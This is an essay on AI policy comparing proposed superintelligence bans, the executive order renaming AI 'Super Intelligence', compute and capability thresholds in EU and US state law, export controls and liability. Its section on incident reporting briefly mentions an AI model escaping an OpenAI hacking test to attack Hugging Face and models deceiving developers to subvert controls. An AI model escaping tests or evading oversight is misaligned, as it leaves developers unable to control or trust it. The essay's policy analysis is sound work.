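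Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

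The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress and was still in committee in early November. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won the House and Senate in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A broad, memorable word like "superintelligence" is more useful in a campaign than a list of test scores, even if it is less useful in court.

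### Bloomington's ordinance and a British bill

In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned AGI. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the ordinance covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. This is far more demanding than the usual definition of AGI. Most researchers would call a system AGI if it only equalled people at every cognitive task, but the ordinance would not cover such a system.

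Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, says the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about the threshold and when AI will reach it. He uses a different test when he explains the danger. AI does a growing share of the work of training AI, he says, and superintelligence would appear when that share reached essentially 100%. But a laboratory could automate all of its training and still produce a model worse than people at many things, which would cross Rollo's threshold without meeting the ordinance's definition.

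Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, considers the ordinance well intentioned but pointless. He compares it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which leaves people asking how strong is too strong. The comparison is apt, though real drug laws avoid the problem by listing substances. A city could similarly list capabilities, but only if it had people qualified to test for them. Cate would rather the city focus on things it controls, such as street cameras, privacy and the technology its police buy.

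Rollo answers that he wants hundreds of cities to pass similar bans and so force state and federal lawmakers to take the issue seriously, and that enforcement was never really the point. A fine of $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year, would not matter to OpenAI. The ban's vagueness does little harm to this plan, since a city can express alarm without knowing exactly what the ban covers. The council dropped possible fines for users and a rule that repealing the ban would require the agreement of 95% of eligible voters.

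Rollo thinks the ordinance could still help individuals get court orders against AI companies that harm them. A judge in such a case would have to decide whether the company's system vastly outperformed any human, which the city has no way to determine.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a bill in Britain also sought to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would depart sharply from Britain's 2021 strategy, which left AI to the regulators of each sector. A medical regulator can judge whether an AI that reads scans is safe for patients, but no sector's regulator has the job of deciding whether a general system is superintelligent. Britain would have to give that job to a body such as the AI Security Institute, which already tests advanced models.

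### The order that made all AI "Super Intelligence"

President Trump has used the word in the opposite way. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order defines the new term the same way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

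Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Existing models fit this definition, as do much simpler systems. A spam filter predicts which messages are unwanted, and the hospital's scan reader predicts which shadows are tumours, so federal agencies should now call both "Super Intelligence". Unlike the other texts, the order is fairly easy to apply, because it doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a system is.

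According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the name was changed because "Super Intelligence" conveys "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". Trump also said that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving AI's public image, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% opposed a new data centre in their community.

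The order has had little legal effect so far. It leaves statutes unchanged and doesn't require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. But it could lead to a new legal definition, because it gave White House science adviser Michael Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" to the President, along with any changes existing laws would need. It is unclear whether Kratsios has submitted a proposal, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

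The new definition must reflect the capabilities that the order describes in its opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking "new forms of creativity". This would be a poor basis for a legal test, because inspectors could disagree about whether a spam filter, for example, amplifies ingenuity, and have no clear way to settle it. A new definition could also affect many federal contracts and grants, which rely on the present definition of AI. If Congress limited the definition to the most advanced systems, a safeguard in those contracts might no longer cover the scan reader, whereas changing only the name would not affect the safeguard. Mondaq also warns that companies could face conflicting rules if states kept the old terms.

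The order makes the debate about superintelligence harder to follow even if the law never changes. An official who announces that a hospital has adopted "Super Intelligence" may mean a program that schedules appointments. Sanders and Casar's bill defines the term for itself, so it would not ban that program, but a voter who heard about the bill and the announcement could easily think it would.

### From a general ban to a narrower one

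These texts assign the decision to different people and give them tests of very different quality:

| Text | Test | Who decides | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI terms of October 2025 | None announced | Expert panel, after OpenAI declares AGI | Would depend on the panel |
| Ban on superintelligence (S. 5493) | Exceeds people across most domains, or could disempower humanity | New department and courts | Probably outside, if the comparison is with professionals |
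| Ban on precursor traits (S. 5493) | Any one of six traits | New department and courts | Some qualify, by the sponsors' description |
| Bloomington's ordinance | Vastly outperforms any human and improves itself | Unsettled | Disputed |
| Executive Order 14434 | Existing legal definition of AI | Federal agencies | All qualify |

Lawmakers could also study superintelligence before legislating against it. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have set up a testing programme to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control. It would also have required officials to propose ways, including nationalisation, to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. A vague term would do little harm in such a programme, as with the Pentagon's steering committee.

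Casar has since moved towards a more specific target. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. This is close to Toner's advice to name particular milestones instead of AGI.

A narrower term still needs a definition. Reason points out that S. 5493 uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If a narrow bill banned any use of AI to improve AI, it would cover an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training software. A ban only on research without any human involvement would let a company comply by having one employee approve each new model without reading the results. Congress would have to set a limit between these two, such as a maximum share of research decisions that AI may make without human review, and give someone outside the company the access to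 check compliance.

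## Policies compared: what each view recommends and what each rule would catch

The main rules for developers of advanced AI do not mention AGI. They apply when a company uses at least a set amount of computing power to train a model, when a test finds a dangerous ability, or when somebody uses AI for a sensitive purpose such as health care. A government's preference among these triggers depends partly on whether it worries more about slow adoption or dangerous capabilities.

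### Policies that help people use AI

If AI pays off only after people reorganise their work, a government can do more for growth by removing obstacles to using AI than by helping companies build better models. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2025 that Chinese models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that China lagged significantly in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They consider America's lead in these three areas the real source of its advantage.

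However, they do not want businesses to adopt AI as fast as possible, and advise them to avoid half-finished products and run careful experiments before automating important work. Medicare's extra payment for mammogram software shows why, since it spread the software quickly without increasing the number of cancers found.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* recommends that governments build digital infrastructure, train people and use AI in essential public services. It argues that people take up AI faster when they see clear benefits and protections. For the hospital, this could mean patient records that software can read, training for radiologists and a settled rule on who pays for a missed tumour. All of these would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

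Sector regulators suit this agenda because they judge products by their effects on particular people. A medical regulator can demand evidence that software for reading scans works on the hospital's own scanners, which no general test of capability provides. But some problems are not clearly the responsibility of any one regulator, as the British government admitted in 2021.

Liability rules apply across sectors. Suppose a company's agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 million of damage to strangers. If the victims can sue, the company would pay an average of $100,000 a year, so it has good reason to spend $40,000 on monitoring that prevents nine in ten of these accidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the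 developers and operators of agents over hacking. Liability works less well for disasters. A company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to those accidents is resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they recommend using AI to look for weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying security experts who find flaws outside the technology industry. They say governments have done so little of this because it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to act on warnings, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by himself.

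### National programmes for adoption

China has set the most ambitious adoption targets. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, aims for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare and government. The targets are hard to interpret because "penetration" might include anyone whose phone has a built-in assistant, in which case officials could meet them without changing how hospitals work.

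In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended actions. It identified slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bigger obstacle to using AI than any shortage of models. To speed adoption, it recommends training, technical standards for sectors such as health care, and "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can try out AI under relaxed rules. The plan has no national adoption target like China's. It also recommends testing the most advanced models for security risks and enforcing export controls more strictly, so it combines parts of both agendas.

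Neither programme has produced results that anyone can clearly credit to it. The share of American firms using AI has risen over the past year, but it was already rising before the plan appeared. In June 2025, two months before China's programme began, the country's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI, about 37% of the population. A higher figure now would not show that the programme worked. Governments could learn more by opening training centres in some regions a year before others, then comparing what firms in each region produce and how many use AI.

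### Policies that restrain dangerous capabilities

Those who worry most about capability want governments to act before a model spreads. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Oversight of internal use matters because unreleased models can do harm too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Incident reports let governments and other companies learn what went wrong.

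The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, contains several of these measures. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

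Licensing goes further because companies would need permission in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a regime in which the government would track and license both the hardware for advanced AI and the creation of new systems, and would license the distribution of those systems. According to the paper, this would probably need substantial new legislation. The proposed bans on superintelligence go further still.

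Narayanan and Kapoor offer three criteria for deciding which of these measures are "extraordinary" and so need a stronger justification. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Licensing every advanced model meets at least the first two. A duty to report accidents meets none of them if Congress passes it as an ordinary law.

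They support the criteria with examples from American history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually limited the ban to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

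The encryption case is a good warning about restrictions on tools that criminals might misuse. It is less relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, for which the developer was directly responsible. Rules on how laboratories run such tests are therefore fairly ordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's second criterion.

### Export controls and a lead of a few months

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even supporters of the controls expect them to widen the American lead by only a few months. If the benefits of AI take decades to spread, a few months make little difference. They call the controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, who can use open models instead. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* also warns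 against relying on a lead in algorithms or chips, and predicts that open models, espionage and the movement of skilled people will erode any lead in algorithms.

The value of a few months' delay depends on which view of AI is right. Suppose the controls delay China by six months. If diffusion takes 20 years, six months is 2.5% of that time. But if the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lead means having agents that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. That lead could matter for a cyber attack, or for research that helps produce the next model.

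The diffusion argument also does not account for the chips companies need to run AI as well as to train it. A country short of chips can have an excellent model but too little computing power for its hospitals and factories to use it. Export controls on chips might therefore slow diffusion in China, and in Ding's theory diffusion matters most for national power. But the controls would also encourage China to make its own chips, so the effect might not last.

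American policy on chip exports to China has changed too often to provide a clean test. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department issued a rule against this on 16 November. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

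### Compute thresholds in Europe and three American states

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance with the rule of thumb

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. Doubling both numbers raises this to 3.6 × 10^25.

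The European Union's AI Act begins with a broader category, the "general-purpose AI model", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even if it doesn't match people at any of them. The European Commission treats 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, images or video, taken together, as a sign that a model qualifies. Developers must document such models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* dates these duties to August 2025.

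The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens in the example would make the model's developer subject to these duties.

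California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's requirement for independent audits. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer above the threshold to publish basic information about a new model when releasing it and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion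 in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons, carries out a cyber attack or similar crime unsupervised, or evades control.

The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports on released models with the EU's disclosures to regulators. But an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that lawmakers removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The EU's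 maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

Illinois is stricter in several ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that large developers need an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent in model safety and may not have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result. Penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations.

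California and Illinois share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". The attack on Hugging Face killed or injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would probably count only under the clause on models that deceive their developers to subvert controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That clause also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and lawyers could dispute whether escaping from the test was part of the same behaviour. The Californian committee notes that lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A government that wants warning of a disaster would also want reports of incidents that caused no harm.

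Compute is predictable, and an outsider with access to a company's records can easily check it. But its link with capability weakens over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for an ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

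The revenue threshold creates another gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train an enormous model without having to publish and follow a risk plan. California's lawmakers wanted to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of size for a company that has barely started selling.

### Capability thresholds, public and secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners,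 which the developer and the government can choose together. The order prohibits using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

This trigger tracks the danger much more closely than a count of operations does, because a small model with strong cyber skills can qualify. But it covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

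Companies cannot look up the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's public criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Secrecy is useful because companies could train their models on a published test and attackers could learn from it. But De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that the government has long published the technical limits in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold so that developers know when to expect a review.

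A secret threshold would matter less if the review were voluntary in practice. Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the software security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. Yet De Mooy reports that while officials were drafting the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review.

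Companies also set their own capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. California's law gives these some legal force, because a large developer must publish its thresholds and related safeguards, and can face a penalty for ignoring its own plan. Companies know their models best and can update their thresholds quickly, but they choose how strict to be. A company may weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's auditors will check whether companies follow their own plans, so a company with lax thresholds could probably pass.

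### Three systems and four triggers

No single trigger works for every kind of danger. The table applies four triggers to a frontier model that its developer uses only for its own research, a modest model that decides which hospital patients doctors see first, and a cheap open model with strong cyber skills.

| System | AGI definition | Training compute | Tested capability | Sector of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
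| Frontier model used only inside its developer | Missed, unless it meets the whole definition | Caught if the law covers internal use | Caught if someone tests it before internal use | Missed |
| Modest model that sorts patients | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Cheap open model with strong cyber skills | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone tests it before release | Missed |

Training the internal model might have taken 2 × 10^26 operations. The model could be excellent at AI research and poor at ordinary office work, so an AGI definition could easily miss it. California's law applies as soon as training starts, but the developer has to manage internal risks only if its revenue is high enough. The EU AI Act is less clear, because its preamble excludes models that a company uses only for research before release but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to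 the relevant duties. A capability test would catch the model if the developer ran it early enough. The federal review probably wouldn't, because it is voluntary and takes place shortly before release. No sector regulator is responsible for what an AI laboratory does with its own research software.

The patient-sorting model has no dangerous skills and needed very little computing power. Suppose its developer trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. Patients who received too little care in the past would then look healthier than they are. If the hospital sees 30,000 emergency patients a year and the model wrongly delays 1% of them, 300 people a year wait too long. Only a rule about medical use would require anyone to look for this mistake.

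The EU lists emergency triage as a high-risk use of AI, which will require risk management, good data and human oversight once those duties take effect. In May, Colorado replaced its broad law on AI in important decisions, including those in health care, with one based on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. A patient might learn from a notice that AI helped rank her, but the notice would not correct a wrong ranking.

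The open model might have 30 billion parameters and be trained on 20 trillion tokens, which would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a twenty-fifth of the American states' threshold. The EU would still treat it as a general-purpose model, with light duties, and the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk if it learned of the model's abilities in time. A good cyber test would identify the danger, but a developer outside the United States has little reason to volunteer for the NSA's test. Once the model is online, the sector trigger can only make the hospital protect itself, because criminals won't seek a regulator's approval before using the model.

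The triggers work better in combination. A low compute threshold can determine which developers have to test their models, and the test results can determine which safeguards they need. Sector rules can cover systems like the patient-sorting model, whatever their size. The open model is the hardest case, because a compute threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless models, and its developer might be beyond the government's reach. Resilience may be the only policy that still works after its release. If the other triggers miss any of the three systems, adding an AGI definition would not catch it.

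### Money, speed and authority

Resilience and training cost more public money than testing a few models. If securing each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals cost $500,000, the bill would be $3 billion, before counting schools or power companies. Rules for AI developers put most of the cost on companies that can afford it, and Illinois charges them for the agency that administers its law. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason politicians find restrictions on AI companies more attractive than resilience.

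Executive Order 14409 already shows the funding problem. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for 2027. Senator Mark Warner has proposed funding retraining, another part of the diffusion agenda, with revenue linked to AI data centres.

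Industry groups argue that regulation is expensive because it slows adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the CCIA, which represents technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, a figure that depends on the CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use for judging rules for frontier developers, which apply to so few companies that removing them would hardly help a hospital install a scan reader. Rules about how hospitals use AI are more likely to slow installation, but they are also the ones that protect patients from a bad ranking.

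If diffusion takes decades, waiting 30 days for a security test before release does the economy very little harm, so the conflict over speed is smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against export controls. They accept that voluntary tests, if governments do them well, could give defenders time to prepare. A licensing system that held up models for a year, or banned open ones, would do much more harm, because defenders and ordinary firms would lose access as well as criminals.

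Disagreements about authority are harder to settle. A government needs one agency with the power to act if it is to stop a dangerous model quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers will keep growing, because people will get around each restriction and officials will ask for stronger ones. They also think a single barrier is fragile, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. Defences spread across hospitals, banks and software companies would not all fail at once, but they would be slow to build and would not stop an accident inside a laboratory.

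The federal government and the states are also competing for authority. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a proposal by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, to let states handle issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This would roughly match each agenda to the level of government best able to carry it out. Fiefia objects to blocking state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, replies that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would set minimum national rules and let states adopt stricter ones. This would protect Illinois's audits but leave companies with different rules in different states.

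The testing and resilience agendas fit together best when testing gives defenders time to strengthen their systems. Executive Order 14409 is meant to provide that time by letting selected partners use a powerful model before its general release, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But De Mooy notes that the government has not published how it selects organisations for early access, and a rural hospital that was selected would still have to pay for the repairs.
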